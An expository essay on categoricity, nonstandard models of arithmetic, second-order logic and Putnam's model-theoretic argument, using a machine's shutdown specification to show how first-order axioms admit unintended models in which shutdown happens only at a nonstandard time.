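# Categoricity, second-order logic and the "just more theory" objection: can a formal specification fix its own meaning?

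## What an unintended model of a specification is

A formal specification is a set of sentences, in a language with exact rules of grammar, that lays down what some system has to do. Engineers write specifications for programs and machines, and mathematicians write them, under the name of axioms, for objects such as the numbers. The people who write them have something particular in mind, but the strings of symbols they write can also be true of things they never considered. Model theory, the branch of logic that studies how formal languages relate to the things they describe, has exact results on when this happens. In first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, a specification with an infinite subject matter always has interpretations that differ from the intended one in more than labelling. In the late 1970s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam turned results of this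 kind into a general challenge about meaning. He argued that any sentence added to pin down an interpretation is one more sentence to interpret.

### Languages, structures and models

A formal language starts from a short list of symbols. Some are logical and keep the same meaning everywhere: "and" (∧), "not", "if … then" (→), "for all" (∀), "there is" (∃), and "equals". The others name particular objects, operations such as +, and properties and relations such as <. The language is first-order when "for all" and "there is" range only over objects, not over sets of objects.

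A sentence in such a language is neither true nor false until someone supplies an interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* illustrates this with "He is killing all of them", which has no truth value until the speaker adds that "he" is Alfonso Arblaster and "them" covers the pigeons in his loft. The speaker has now specified what the expressions refer to and which class of objects "all" ranges over. Together these make a structure, which consists of a domain of objects and what each symbol of the language stands for in it. A name stands for one object, a property symbol for a set of objects, a relation symbol like < for a set of pairs, and an operation symbol for a function on the domain.

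A theory is a set of sentences, so a specification is a theory. A model of the theory is a structure in which all its sentences are true. (Engineers often use "model" for the description itself, but here it means the structure that fits the description.) The intended model is the structure the specification's writers meant to describe, and every other model is deviant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a deviant model a "misinterpretation" that makes the sentence true. The term fits because someone who interprets the specification this way follows the rules of the language but gets the intended meaning wrong.

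Some structures differ only in which objects fill the places. One example is the numbers 0, 1, 2, … with the operation "add one", and the even numbers 0, 2, 4, … with the operation "add two". If each n is paired with 2n, whatever holds of some numbers in the first structure holds of their partners in the second. Two structures are isomorphic when their objects can be paired one to one, with none left over, so that the pairing preserves every relation and operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *First-order Model Theory* notes that isomorphic structures make exactly the same sentences true. No set of sentences can therefore separate them, so the most a theory could achieve is to be categorical, which means that all its models are isomorphic to one another.

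Not every theory is meant to describe a single structure. *Structure and Categoricity* (Button and Walsh, 2016) contrasts arithmetic, which has one definite subject, with group theory, which is useful because many different structures satisfy its axioms. Specifications for machines usually combine the two aims. Someone writing a safety rule may not care how the machine works inside, and so deliberately leave that open, but care a great deal about what counts as a moment of time.

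### The shutdown rule

Consider a machine with a stop button. Someone presses the button at time 0, and the specification requires a later time at which the machine is off:

∃t (t > 0 ∧ Off(t))

Times are the ticks of a clock, so the specification also needs axioms for counting. The usual choice is first-order Peano arithmetic, PA for short. Its symbols are 0, S (for "the next number after"), +, · and <. A handful of its axioms are simple facts: 0 comes next after nothing, different numbers have different successors, every number except 0 is a successor, and addition and multiplication follow the schoolbook rules. The strength of PA lies in induction. Enayat (2026), in *Hamid Lessan's Models of Arithmetic*, gives it in the current form, as one axiom for each formula φ of the language:

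(φ(0, y) ∧ ∀x (φ(x, y) → φ(Sx, y))) → ∀x φ(x, y)

Induction for a formula φ means that if φ is true of 0, and is true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every number. The letter y marks a parameter (there may be several), which lets φ mention particular numbers besides x, as "x is less than y" does. In the shutdown specification, φ may also contain the symbol Off, so induction covers facts about the machine as well as facts about numbers. PA has infinitely many axioms because it has a separate induction axiom for each formula. A single induction axiom about all sets of numbers would belong to second-order logic.

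The terms 0, S0, SS0 and so on are the numerals, written from here on as 0, 1, 2 and so on. In the intended model every time has a numeral. The rule sets no deadline. It was meant to allow a machine to run for a million ticks after the button is pressed and then stop, but not to run for ever.

### Building the deviant model

The construction relies on the compactness theorem: a first-order theory has a model if every finite part of it has one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Compactness Theorem* gives a short argument for it. Suppose a first-order theory has no model. Then every sentence follows from it, including contradictions, and in first-order logic whatever follows from a theory can be proved from it. A proof is finite, so a proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many of the theory's sentences. Those sentences form a finite part of the theory that has no model.

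Now enlarge the shutdown specification. Add a new name, c, and let induction cover formulas that contain it. Add the axiom that the machine is off exactly from c onward:

∀t (Off(t) ↔ t ≥ c)

Then add infinitely many more axioms: c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, and so on through all the numerals.

Any finite part of this enlarged theory contains only finitely many of the sentences c > n. Let k be the largest numeral in those sentences, or 0 if there are none. Let the times be the ordinary numbers, let c stand for k + 1, and let Off be true of k + 1 and everything after it. Every sentence in the finite part is now true. The shutdown rule holds because the machine is off at k + 1. Induction holds because it works for every set of ordinary numbers, including the one Off picks out. None of these models is strange. If k is a million, for example, the model describes a machine that stops at tick 1,000,001.

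So every finite part has a model, and by compactness the whole theory has one. In that model c stands for something greater than 0, 1, 2, and whatever any other numeral stands for. The machine is off at c, so the shutdown rule is true, but it is on at 0, 1, 2, and every other time that anyone could reach by counting. Deleting the name c from the language doesn't change the domain or the off-times, so every sentence of the original specification is still true. The original specification therefore has a model in which the machine never stops in the intended sense.

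MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic* also adds a new constant greater than every numeral, and uses it to show that true arithmetic has unintended models. The shutdown example differs only in using the constant to describe a machine.

Elements like c are nonstandard numbers, meaning that no finite number of steps from zero reaches them. Every model of PA begins with a copy of 0, 1, 2, …, and any nonstandard numbers come after it, because it follows from PA that anything below 5, for example, is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Since c has a successor and a predecessor, and so do they, c sits in a block ordered like the integers, endless in both directions. Twice c is larger than c + 1, c + 2 and so on, so it belongs to a later block. Either c or c + 1 is even, so there is also a number about half the size of c, and it lies in an earlier block. A countable nonstandard model (one whose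 elements could be listed as first, second, third and so on) consists of the ordinary numbers followed by copies of the integers, and these copies are ordered like the rational numbers. Myasnikov and Nikolaev (2024), in *Nonstandard polynomials*, add that although this ordering is easy to describe, no algorithm can carry out addition or multiplication in such a model.

So the machine's clock has no first nonstandard tick. Counting back from c, one tick at a time, would never reach the tick when the button was pressed.

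### Why induction does not exclude it

An obvious objection is that induction makes the rule false. The machine is on at tick 0, and whenever it is on at a tick that anyone can count to, it is on at the next, so by induction it should always be on.

The induction axiom for "on" has two conditions, and the second fails in the deviant model. This condition is that for every time t, including nonstandard times, if the machine is on at t then it is on at t + 1. Since c is not 0, there is a time c − 1, and the machine is on at c − 1 but off at c. An "if … then" sentence with a false condition is true, so the axiom is true but doesn't imply that the machine is always on. An observer who counts up from the button press never reaches the step where the condition fails.

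The specification has infinitely many other induction axioms, some of which involve Off in complicated ways. They all hold because Off(t) is defined as t ≥ c in this model. Replacing Off(t) with t ≥ c turns any formula into an equivalent formula of pure arithmetic with c as a parameter, and PA already has induction for such formulas. By the same argument, induction for the larger language holds in any nonstandard model of PA if the machine is defined to be off from some nonstandard element onward, whichever element is chosen.

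The construction would have failed if the machine were on at all the standard times and off at all the nonstandard ones. It would then be on at 0, and on at the next tick whenever it was on at a tick, but not always on. That violates induction, so the structure would not be a model of the specification. More generally, no formula picks out exactly the standard numbers in a nonstandard model, even with parameters, a fact Myasnikov and Nikolaev call crucial. It follows that a formula true of all the standard numbers is also true of every number up to some nonstandard one, a result known as overspill. In the shutdown example, if the machine is on at every time reachable by counting, it is also on for a stretch beyond. Induction therefore limits what an unintended model can look like but doesn't rule one out.

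The same fact blocks the most natural repair, an axiom that every time is reachable by counting. First-order logic has no formula for "reachable by counting". It can still rule out some unintended numbers. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, an essay in dialogue form, considers three extra numbers that follow one another in a circle. The formula x ≠ SSSx is true of 0, and if it is true of a number it is true of the next, so by induction it is true of every number. It would be false of the numbers in the circle, so there can be no such circle. Similar formulas rule out circles of every other length. The essay then tries to derive a contradiction from a single extra chain, by adding a nonstandard number to itself and by halving it. Each attempt shows only that there must be more chains, and the chains fit together without contradiction.

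### Why more first-order axioms do not help

PA leaves some arithmetical questions open, so a stronger theory might have fewer models. The strongest candidate is true arithmetic, the set of all first-order sentences true of the ordinary numbers. Nobody could write this theory down, but suppose the specification included all of it.

The same argument works if the specification includes all of true arithmetic. In the construction above, each finite part has a model whose times are the ordinary numbers, and every sentence of true arithmetic is true of those numbers. True arithmetic is a complete theory, meaning that it settles every sentence of its own language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to show that a complete theory can still fail to be categorical, and so fail to fix what it is about.

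Placing arithmetic within a larger theory of real numbers and sets does not rule out nonstandard numbers. Compactness applies to the larger language too, so the larger theory also has models that contain them. MIT OpenCourseWare therefore describes the reply that nobody studies the numbers in isolation as easy but not useful.

The point generalises. Take any first-order axioms at all about the machine and its clock. Suppose that for every k the axioms allow an ordinary history, with ordinary times, in which the machine is still on through tick k. Add the sentences "on at 0", "on at 1", "on at 2" and so on without end. Each finite part of the result has a model, so the whole has one. Hence any first-order requirement that lets shutdown come arbitrarily late also lets it come after every time that anyone could count to. (A clause with a deadline, such as "off by tick 10", gives the construction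 no room, since the numerals up to 10 keep their places in every model.)

Off is a free predicate, meaning that the specification contains no program whose steps determine when the machine is off. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* discusses a case where there is such a program, that of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer running a fixed program. A Turing machine may run at every ordinary tick and yet halt at a nonstandard tick in some nonstandard model of PA. Extra axioms can exclude such models. The program determines the state at each tick, so "this program never halts" amounts to a sentence of arithmetic. If that sentence is true, true arithmetic contains it, and the program doesn't halt at any tick, standard or not, in any model of true arithmetic. Truths about numbers can't exclude unintended models of the shutdown rule in this way, because none of them bears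 on when someone switches the machine off.

### The Löwenheim–Skolem theorems

A second pair of results, the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems, also gives unintended models, this time ones that differ in size. Infinite sets come in different sizes. The natural numbers can be paired one to one with the even numbers, but not with the real numbers, because there are too many reals. The theorems show that first-order sentences cannot fix which infinite size a model has. For a language with countably many formulas, such as the language of PA, they can be stated as follows.

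- The downward theorem: an uncountable structure contains smaller structures, of every smaller infinite size down to the countable, in which the same sentences are true.
- The upward theorem: an infinite structure has extensions of every larger size in which the same sentences are true.

The upward theorem also follows from compactness. Given a set of any size, we add to the theory a new name for each member of the set, and axioms stating that no two of the names stand for the same object. Any finite part of the expanded theory requires only finitely many different objects, so an infinite model of the original theory can satisfy it. By compactness, the whole expanded theory has a model, which must be at least as large as the set of names. If it is too large, the downward theorem gives a model of the right size. Although the upward theorem bears Thoralf Skolem's name, the Stanford Encyclopedia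 of Philosophy reports that Alfred Tarski proved it first, and that Skolem did not believe it because he did not believe in uncountable sizes.

Together the theorems show that a countable first-order theory with an infinite model has models of every infinite size, which Button and Walsh state as a single result. Isomorphic structures have the same size because their objects pair off one to one, so a theory with models of different sizes has non-isomorphic models and is not categorical. The same argument works with larger sizes for languages with uncountably many symbols, so no first-order theory with an infinite model is categorical. Every model of PA is infinite, so this applies to the shutdown specification whatever else it contains. It would not apply if the clock had a last tick, because ordinary first-order sentences could then list the finitely many ticks and their relations, and so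 fix the structure completely.

Considering only countable models would rule out the unintended models of some theories, but not those of arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem to a nonstandard model of arithmetic and obtains a countable one that is still nonstandard. The machine that stops only at c can therefore exist in a model no bigger than the intended one. Comparing the sizes of models is a quick way to prove that categoricity fails, but the problem for the shutdown rule comes from how time steps are ordered in the deviant model.

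### The wrong structure and the wrong objects

The deviant model described so far has a different structure from the intended one, because its times do not pair off with 0, 1, 2, … in a way that preserves their order. A specification can also be true of a model that has exactly the right structure but contains the wrong objects.

We can produce such a model without a theorem, using what Button and Walsh call the push-through construction. It takes any structure, pairs its objects one to one with the objects of some other collection, and lets each symbol stand for the partner of whatever it stood for before. The new structure is isomorphic to the old one, so the same sentences are true in both.

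Suppose the shutdown rule is meant for machine A, and another building contains machine B, which has its own clock and stop button. Somebody presses both buttons. A keeps running, while B stops at tick 5 and stays off. The rule is false under its intended reading. Now let the times be the ticks of B's clock and let Off stand for B's being off. Under this reading, the rule and every axiom of PA are true, and the structure contains no nonstandard numbers. The structure is isomorphic to the history of an A that obeyed the rule, so no sentence in the language of the specification is true of an obedient A and false of B.

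Mathematicians have good reason not to worry about this kind of deviance. Button and Walsh recall Paul Benacerraf's observation that arithmetic is the same whether we identify the numbers with John von Neumann's sets or Ernst Zermelo's, as long as the objects form the right sort of progression. But anyone who specifies a machine does have to worry, because a stop rule that is true of some other machine is no use to the person standing in front of this one.

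The two kinds of deviance also call for different remedies. A logic stronger than first-order logic might exclude the nonstandard times, and the classic proposal is second-order induction. Categoricity, if it can be achieved, would exclude every model with the wrong structure. It would not exclude models with the right structure but the wrong objects, because any theory that is true in a structure, categorical or not, is also true in every isomorphic copy of it. Putnam's permutation argument uses these remaining models. Button and Walsh therefore distinguish two questions. One is what makes the numeral "27" stand for one object rather than another. The other, which categoricity is an answer to, is what makes a whole theory pick out a single structure, up to isomorphism.

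## The case that second-order axioms fix the natural numbers

The deviant clock in the shutdown example satisfies PA because PA has induction axioms only for sets of ticks that some formula defines, and no formula defines the set of ticks reachable by counting. An obvious response is to apply induction to every set of ticks, whether or not a formula defines it. The German mathematician Richard Dedekind took this approach in 1888, long before logicians distinguished first-order from second-order logic, and proved that the resulting axioms have only one model up to isomorphism. The theorem is undisputed, but there is disagreement about what a person must already understand to use it.

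### One induction axiom

Second-order logic adds variables for sets of objects, and for relations and functions, and lets "for all" and "there is" apply to them. Second-order Peano arithmetic, PA2, then needs only three axioms:

- 0 is not a successor: ∀x Sx ≠ 0
- Different numbers have different successors: ∀x∀y (Sx = Sy → x = y)
- Induction: ∀X ((X(0) ∧ ∀x (X(x) → X(Sx))) → ∀x X(x))

Here X is a set variable and X(x) means that x belongs to X. By the third axiom, a set contains every number if it contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. PA's axiom that every number except 0 is a successor is now redundant, because it follows by induction on the set of 0 and all successors. The primitive symbols for addition and multiplication are also unnecessary, because second-order logic can define both operations. Addition, for example, is the only function for which x + 0 = x and x + Sy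 = S(x + y).

Maddy and Väänänen (2022), in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments*, quote a letter in which Dedekind explained why he needed to talk about sets. The first two axioms allow a system to contain, besides the numbers, "alien intruders" on which the successor operation also works. Dedekind saw that it would be circular to exclude them by keeping only what can be reached from 0 in a finite number of steps, because "finite number" was part of what he was trying to define. He instead kept only the elements that belong to every set that contains 0 and is closed under successor. This restriction is equivalent to the induction axiom.

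Dedekind wanted to show that arithmetic rests on laws of thought alone, without intuitions of space or time, and he counted forming sets among those laws. Maddy and Väänänen judge that he succeeded. But he was not trying to answer someone who doubts that "all sets of numbers" has a definite meaning, and most of the later difficulties come from using his theorem to do so.

### Dedekind's theorem

Take two models of PA2, one with domain N, zero 0 and successor S, the other with N′, 0′ and S′. Assume that in each model the set variables range over every subset of the domain. We want to pair off their members so that 0 goes with 0′ and, whenever x goes with y, S(x) goes with S′(y).

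The map f should send 0 to 0′, and whenever it sends x to y it should send Sx to S′y. These conditions refer to the map they are supposed to define, so we still have to show that such a map exists. Väänänen (2026), in *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux*, mentions a way to do this. Let f be the intersection of all relations between N and N′ that contain (0, 0′) and that contain (Sx, S′y) whenever they contain (x, y). Then f is the smallest such relation. Call y a partner of x if (x, y) is in f.

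1. **Every member of N has exactly one partner.** We use induction in N. Clearly 0 has the partner 0′. If it had another partner y, we could delete the pair (0, y) and still have a relation of the right kind, because 0 is not a successor and so no step leads to that pair. But f is the smallest such relation, so it has no pair to spare. Now suppose x has exactly one partner, y. Then Sx has the partner S′y. We could delete any other pair (Sx, z) as before: a step leading to it would have to start from x, since S is one-to-one, and the only pair starting from x leads to (Sx, S′y).

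2. **Different members of N have different partners.** This is another induction in N. No successor Sw shares the partner of 0, because the partner of Sw is a successor in N′ and 0′ is not. Suppose x shares its partner with nothing else. Anything that shared the partner of Sx would have to be a successor, Sw. Since S′ is one-to-one, w and x would then have the same partner, so w would be x.

3. **Every member of N′ is a partner.** This time we use induction in N′. The set of partners contains 0′. If it contains y, the partner of some x, it also contains S′y, the partner of Sx. By the induction axiom, as it applies to N′, the set of partners is the whole of N′.

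So f is a one-to-one correspondence between the two domains, and it preserves zero and successor. Short inductions show that it also preserves sums and products, so the two models are isomorphic.

Step 3 needs second-order induction because we applied the induction axiom of N′ to a set that we had described using the other model, N, and that set may not be definable in the vocabulary of N′. Suppose that N is the ordinary numbers and N′ is a nonstandard model of PA. The first two steps still work, since every set of ordinary numbers obeys induction. The set of partners is then the standard part of N′, which contains 0′ and is closed under successor but leaves out all the nonstandard numbers. PA has no induction axiom for this set, but the induction axiom of PA2 covers it if it is among the sets X ranges over, and in that case N′ violates the axiom and is not a model of PA2.

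### The shutdown rule with second-order induction

Replacing PA with PA2 in the shutdown specification rules out the deviant history, in which the machine stops only at c, a tick that can't be reached by counting from 0. The ticks that can be reached this way form a set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, but not c. The second-order induction axiom requires any such set to contain every tick, so it is false of this clock. In every remaining model, the ticks are arranged like 0, 1, 2, …, so a machine that is off at some tick after 0 has stopped after finitely many ticks.

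The specification as a whole is still not categorical, and its writers wouldn't want it to be. A history in which the machine stops at tick 5 and one in which it runs to tick 1,000,001 are both models, and they are not isomorphic. What PA2 fixes is the clock. (Nor does it do anything about machine B in the other building, whose clock has the right structure too.)

The compactness construction that produced the deviant model also fails. If we add a new name c to PA2, with the sentences c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on, each finite part of the resulting theory has a model, but the whole theory has none, because every element of a model of PA2 has a numeral. So the compactness theorem is false for second-order logic, at least if X ranges over every subset of the domain.

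### Full and Henkin semantics

That proviso about X is one of two standard ways to interpret the language. Under full semantics, set variables range over every subset of the domain, and relation and function variables range over every relation and function on it. The American logician Leon Henkin introduced the alternative in 1950. A Henkin model has a domain together with a collection of its subsets, relations and functions, and the second-order variables range only over that collection. The collection can't be arbitrary, because the comprehension axioms must hold. For sets, there is one for each formula φ that doesn't contain X free:

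∃X ∀x (X(x) ↔ φ(x))

Under Henkin semantics, the collection of sets that the quantifiers range over must include every set that a formula defines, but it may omit other subsets of the domain. The formula may itself quantify over sets and may mention particular numbers and sets as parameters. Turner (2018), in *What's So Bad about Second-Order Logic?*, compares full semantics to the abundant view of properties, on which every collection of things, however miscellaneous, corresponds to some property, and Henkin semantics to the sparse view, on which some collections correspond to none.

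Dedekind's theorem doesn't hold for Henkin models. We can prove this using first-order compactness again, because Väänänen (2025), in *Model theory of second order logic*, shows how to treat a Henkin model as a first-order structure with two sorts of object, numbers and sets. A relation symbol E holds between a number and a set when the number belongs to the set. We leave out relation and function variables for simplicity.

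We can write PA2 as a first-order theory in this two-sorted language. We use all of PA's arithmetical axioms for + and ·, state induction as a single sentence about all objects of the sort "set", and add all the comprehension axioms and an axiom that sets with the same members are identical. We then add c and the same sentences about it. Any finite part of the resulting theory is true of the ordinary numbers with all their subsets, so by compactness the whole theory has a model. The objects of the sort "set" in that model need not be sets, but we can replace each of them with the actual set of numbers that bear E to it. This gives a Henkin model of PA2, with comprehension, in which c is nonstandard.

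The ordinary numbers in this model form a subset of its domain, but X doesn't take that subset as a value, because if it did, the induction axiom would be false. Comprehension then implies that no formula defines the subset, even one with quantifiers over sets.

Henkin's semantics again allows the machine that stops only at c. Comprehension guarantees that there is a set of the ticks from c onward, and if Off stands for that set, the shutdown rule is true along with PA2 and every comprehension axiom. The second-order specification excludes this history if its writer means "every subset", but the same symbols still allow it if a reader takes them in Henkin's way.

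PA2 is still stronger than PA under Henkin semantics. Väänänen stresses that second-order logic read in this way amounts to first-order logic plus strong axioms that resemble those of set theory. With full comprehension, for instance, PA2 proves that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if PA is consistent. So the Henkin reading rules out some deviant models of PA, but not all. For example, it rules out those in which a search for a contradiction in PA succeeds at a nonstandard tick.

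### Why no proof system captures the full reading

No list of inference rules whose proofs a computer can check yields everything that follows from PA2 under full semantics. The reason is PA2's categoricity, the property that made it attractive. Such a list could have settled which semantics is in force, because a person who adopted the rules would thereby have adopted the full reading.

All full models of PA2 are isomorphic, so they agree about every sentence of arithmetic. So for any such sentence φ, either φ or its negation follows from PA2. Since PA2 has finitely many axioms, we can join them into one sentence. Väänänen (2025) points out that truth in a structure with a categorical description then reduces to validity: φ is true of the numbers exactly when "if PA2, then φ" is true in every full structure. Suppose a mechanical proof system could prove all the sentences that are true in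 every full structure, and no others. For any φ, a computer could search through all possible proofs until it found one for "if PA2, then φ" or "if PA2, then not φ", and it would always find one. It could therefore decide every arithmetical question, including whether an arbitrary program halts. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this, so no such proof system exists.

Kurt Gödel had noticed the difference between first-order and second-order logic even earlier. Väänänen reports that Gödel announced at a meeting in Königsberg in 1930 that second-order logic has no complete axiomatisation. He also reports that a related passage in Gödel's doctoral thesis is missing from the published version, which may have slowed recognition of how much the two logics differ.

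The usual rules for second-order logic are the first-order rules, extended to the new variables, plus comprehension. Whatever they prove is true in all full models, and Henkin showed that they prove exactly the sentences that are true in all Henkin models. So everything derived from PA2 by these rules is also true in the Henkin models of PA2 that contain nonstandard numbers. The full reading changes what follows from the axioms but not what anyone can derive from them by these rules, and a critic will ask where else the difference could lie.

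### Why one might trust the full reading anyway

Some philosophers think that the full reading needs no defence, a position Button and Walsh call starting with full logic. On this view, we understand "every subset" perfectly well, and Dedekind's theorem then explains how a few finite sentences pin down an infinite structure. Button and Walsh name Daniel Isaacson as a recent defender. The position has some merit, because an explanation of any logic has to leave some words undefined, and nobody asks for a theory of "not" before agreeing to reason with it. The critic who prefers first-order logic also takes for granted the idea of a finite formula and a finite proof, which looks a lot like the idea of a natural number.

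The American philosopher Stewart Shapiro offers an argument instead of a starting point. As Button and Walsh reconstruct it, mathematical practice gives us every reason to think that there is one natural number structure and that mathematicians succeed in talking about it. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, first-order resources can't account for this. So we must have access to something stronger, and second-order logic is the best explanation of what that is. (In later work Shapiro also denies that one can separate logic sharply from mathematics, so that a grasp of full second-order logic and a grasp of the numbers may come together and support each other.)

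A defender can also point out that nobody came to believe PA's infinitely many induction axioms one at a time. When a mathematician adds a new predicate to the language, such as Off, she extends induction to formulas containing it without looking for new evidence. The natural explanation is that she believed a general principle about all sets or properties from the start, and that PA's induction axioms are only the part of it that a first-order language can express.

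I find Shapiro's kind of argument persuasive only up to a point.

This argument starts from the premise that arithmetic is definite, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that. It also supports only the use of some logic stronger than first-order logic, which need not be as strong as full second-order logic. But very few people doubt the premise. PA2 under full semantics is a good answer for someone who accepts that "finitely many ticks" has a definite meaning and wants to know how a written specification could express it.

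### Kreisel and the continuum hypothesis

The same style of argument applies well beyond arithmetic. Georg Cantor's continuum hypothesis is the conjecture that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of all reals. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard first-order axioms of set theory, ZFC, can neither refute nor prove it if they are consistent. The second-order version, ZFC2, replaces the axioms that ZFC gives formula by formula with single axioms about all properties and functions.

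In 1930 Ernst Zermelo proved something close to categoricity for these axioms: of any two full models of ZFC2, one is isomorphic to an initial segment of the other (possibly the whole of it). Hamkins and Solberg (2020) sketch the proof in *Categorical large cardinals and the tension between categoricity and set-theoretic reflection*. Sets are built in layers, starting from nothing, and each new layer contains all the subsets of the one before. A full model of ZFC2 has no endless descending chains of membership and contains every subset of each of its sets, so its layers match those of any other full model for as long as both continue. Full models can therefore differ only in height, and logicians call a theory with this property quasi-categorical.

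The continuum hypothesis is about sets of real numbers, which appear only a couple of layers above the natural numbers. All full models of ZFC2 share those layers, so the hypothesis is true in all of them or false in all of them. ZFC2 therefore settles it, although nobody can tell which way.

Philosophers usually credit the logician Georg Kreisel with concluding, in the late 1960s, that the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value. Maddy and Väänänen doubt that this was his main point, and read him as separating two kinds of independence. Zermelo's earlier second-order axioms leave the replacement axiom open, just as second-order geometry leaves Euclid's parallel postulate open. But Zermelo's axioms do not leave the continuum hypothesis open, so the popular comparison between Cohen's result and non-Euclidean geometry is misleading. In an endnote, Kreisel himself asked whether it is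 circular to use second-order notions, which involve the concept of set, in axioms for that concept.

Hamkins and Solberg argue that if someone doubts that "all subsets" has a definite meaning in set theory, it doesn't help to explain the phrase with a logic whose quantifiers range over all subsets. They quote an analogy from Hamkins's earlier work. Whatever the future brings, a person will die at some time and place, but this doesn't show that the time and place are already determined. Similarly, the continuum hypothesis is either true or false in every background universe of sets, but it doesn't follow that there is one right answer.

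They think that the objection applies equally to Dedekind's theorem. Logically it does, but there is less reason to doubt that arithmetic is definite than that the continuum hypothesis is. With Cohen's method, set theorists can pass from one universe of sets to another that has the same natural numbers but the opposite answer to the continuum hypothesis, so a person can think the hypothesis indefinite without doubting that arithmetic is definite. If a sentence of arithmetic is true in one universe and false in another, the two must have different natural numbers, and at least one must contain numbers that are nonstandard relative to the other. The definiteness that Shapiro takes as evident is much more plausible for the numbers than for sets of reals.

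### Trading numbers for sets

In the online essay *Logical Pinpointing*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) imagines a logician who has never heard of numbers and who keeps finding unwanted models for each description of them, first with loops and then with extra chains that have no beginning. Second-order induction rules out the extra chains, because some property is true all along the chain from 0 and false on the extra ones. The logician then announces that the axioms have narrowed the possibilities to a single model up to isomorphism, in which every meaningful statement about numbers is already true or false. Yudkowsky concludes that the axioms make the word "numbers" refer to numbers and not to something else, and that studying numbers is equivalent to studying what follows from the axioms.

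The economist Steven Landsburg replied to Yudkowsky in *Accounting for Numbers* (2012), a post on his blog The Big Questions. One of his objections is that second-order logic isn't really logic. Logic should let us draw inferences from the form of sentences without knowing what they mean, but no mechanical rules capture second-order consequence, so we would have to understand the meanings first. Another is that the uniqueness theorem needs a good deal of set theory, so Yudkowsky avoids taking numbers as given only by taking sets as given. Yet people understood numbers for thousands of years before anyone had a theory of sets. Landsburg prefers to say that numbers are "out there" and that we have direct intuitive access to them.

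Landsburg overstates the first objection when he adds that no computer can check second-order proofs. Computers can check proofs that use the standard rules and comprehension, but no sound set of rules that a computer can check yields every full consequence. That limit is enough to undermine Yudkowsky's equivalence if "what follows" means what someone could derive. If it means full consequence, then Landsburg is right that meaning comes first.

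The second objection confuses two things that a theorem might need, axioms about sets and a shared range for its set variables. Dedekind's proof needs only very weak axioms about sets. Maddy and Väänänen cite a result of Stephen Simpson and Keita Yokoyama that a system weaker than PA is enough. But the theorem fixes one structure for everybody only if everybody's set variables range over the same sets, and weakening the axioms doesn't ensure that.

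Yudkowsky could also make a more modest claim, that people who agree about which sets of numbers exist must also agree about the numbers. Suppose two such people are discussing a property. One proves that 0 has it and that whenever a number has it, so does the next. The other accepts the proof but insists that it covers only the "small" numbers. Second-order induction shows that the second person is using the word "number" incorrectly. This is useful even to Landsburg, who otherwise has no way to explain which of the things "out there" his intuition is about. However, it doesn't resolve a disagreement about the sets themselves.

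### Second-order logic as a part of set theory

Väänänen goes further than Landsburg and argues that second-order logic is a fragment of set theory. Second-order quantifiers range over the subsets of a domain, while set theory goes on to sets of subsets, sets of those, and so on. The two can't be compared directly because their formal languages differ. But if we read second-order logic in the two-sorted way, its axioms look like those of a set theory that allows objects other than sets and lacks the power set and replacement axioms.

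Second-order logic is weak as a set theory, because its axioms are consistent with there being only one object. From these axioms we can prove, without using semantic notions, that any two structures satisfying Dedekind's conditions are isomorphic, but we can't prove that such a structure exists. To prove that, we have to assume that the domain is large enough, as set theory does with its axiom of infinity.

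Väänänen's most telling argument about Dedekind's theorem is that without set theory, we would have no way to exclude Henkin models that aren't full. In set theory, we can define a full model as one whose second-order variables range over the whole power set of the domain. This definition also makes second-order logic depend on which sets exist. For example, one second-order sentence has a full model if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true. By contrast, in first-order logic a sentence has a model exactly when no contradiction follows from it by the rules.

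If this is right, second-order logic can't give set theory a definiteness it lacks. It doesn't follow that the full reading of PA2 is indefinite. Someone who thinks that "all sets of natural numbers" has a clear meaning can accept everything Väänänen writes and still use Dedekind's theorem. But she can't offer the theorem as independent evidence that the phrase has a clear meaning.

Turner describes a way for defenders to resist the reduction to sets. "Fido is brown" commits a speaker to Fido but not to an extra object, brownness. So "Fido is somehow", which generalises over the position of "brown", needn't commit the speaker to such an object either. On this view second-order quantifiers don't range over sets or anything else, and a defender can explain their meaning in a language that is itself second-order.

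This may well free second-order logic from a commitment to sets, but it answers only part of the complaint. We can still ask whether "every way for ticks to be" covers being reachable by counting, just as we could ask whether "every set of ticks" covers the set of reachable ones. Hamkins and Solberg argue that any background account, whether of sets, pluralities or concepts, either rests on stated principles that are incomplete, as first-order axioms are, or assumes the definiteness it was supposed to establish. Putnam had concluded in 1980 that, since the use of the formalism fits Henkin models as well as full ones, anyone who insists on the full ones must credit the mind with "special powers" of grasping second-order notions.

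## Putnam's reply that every added constraint is just more theory

Putnam (1980) made his remark about special powers near the end of a broader argument in *Models and Reality*. The paper, which began as his presidential address to the Association for Symbolic Logic in December 1977, argues against a position he called moderate realism. Moderate realists think that words refer to things that exist independently of us, and that sentences are true or false because of how those things are. They also want to explain understanding as a natural process, without positing a mysterious faculty for grasping abstract objects. Platonists posit such a faculty, and verificationists explain understanding in terms of proof and evidence, so neither has to explain how a naturally evolved mind selects one model from many. Putnam argued that moderate realists do have to explain this, and can't.

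### The argument

With its premises numbered, the argument runs as follows.

1. If someone's words have a single intended interpretation, something must single it out.
2. A naturalist can appeal only to how people use the language. That comes down to theoretical constraints, which are the sentences they accept, and operational constraints, which are the observations and measurements that those sentences have to fit.
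3. Many models satisfy both kinds of constraint, and they disagree about what the words stand for.
4. Anyone who proposes a further constraint has to state it. The statement then belongs to the theory, and many models satisfy the enlarged theory too.
5. So nothing singles out an intended interpretation.

Putnam found this conclusion absurd and used it to argue that the moderate realist must be wrong about something. Button (2013) stresses in *The Limits of Realism* that Putnam never embraced scepticism about meaning, although readers often think he did.

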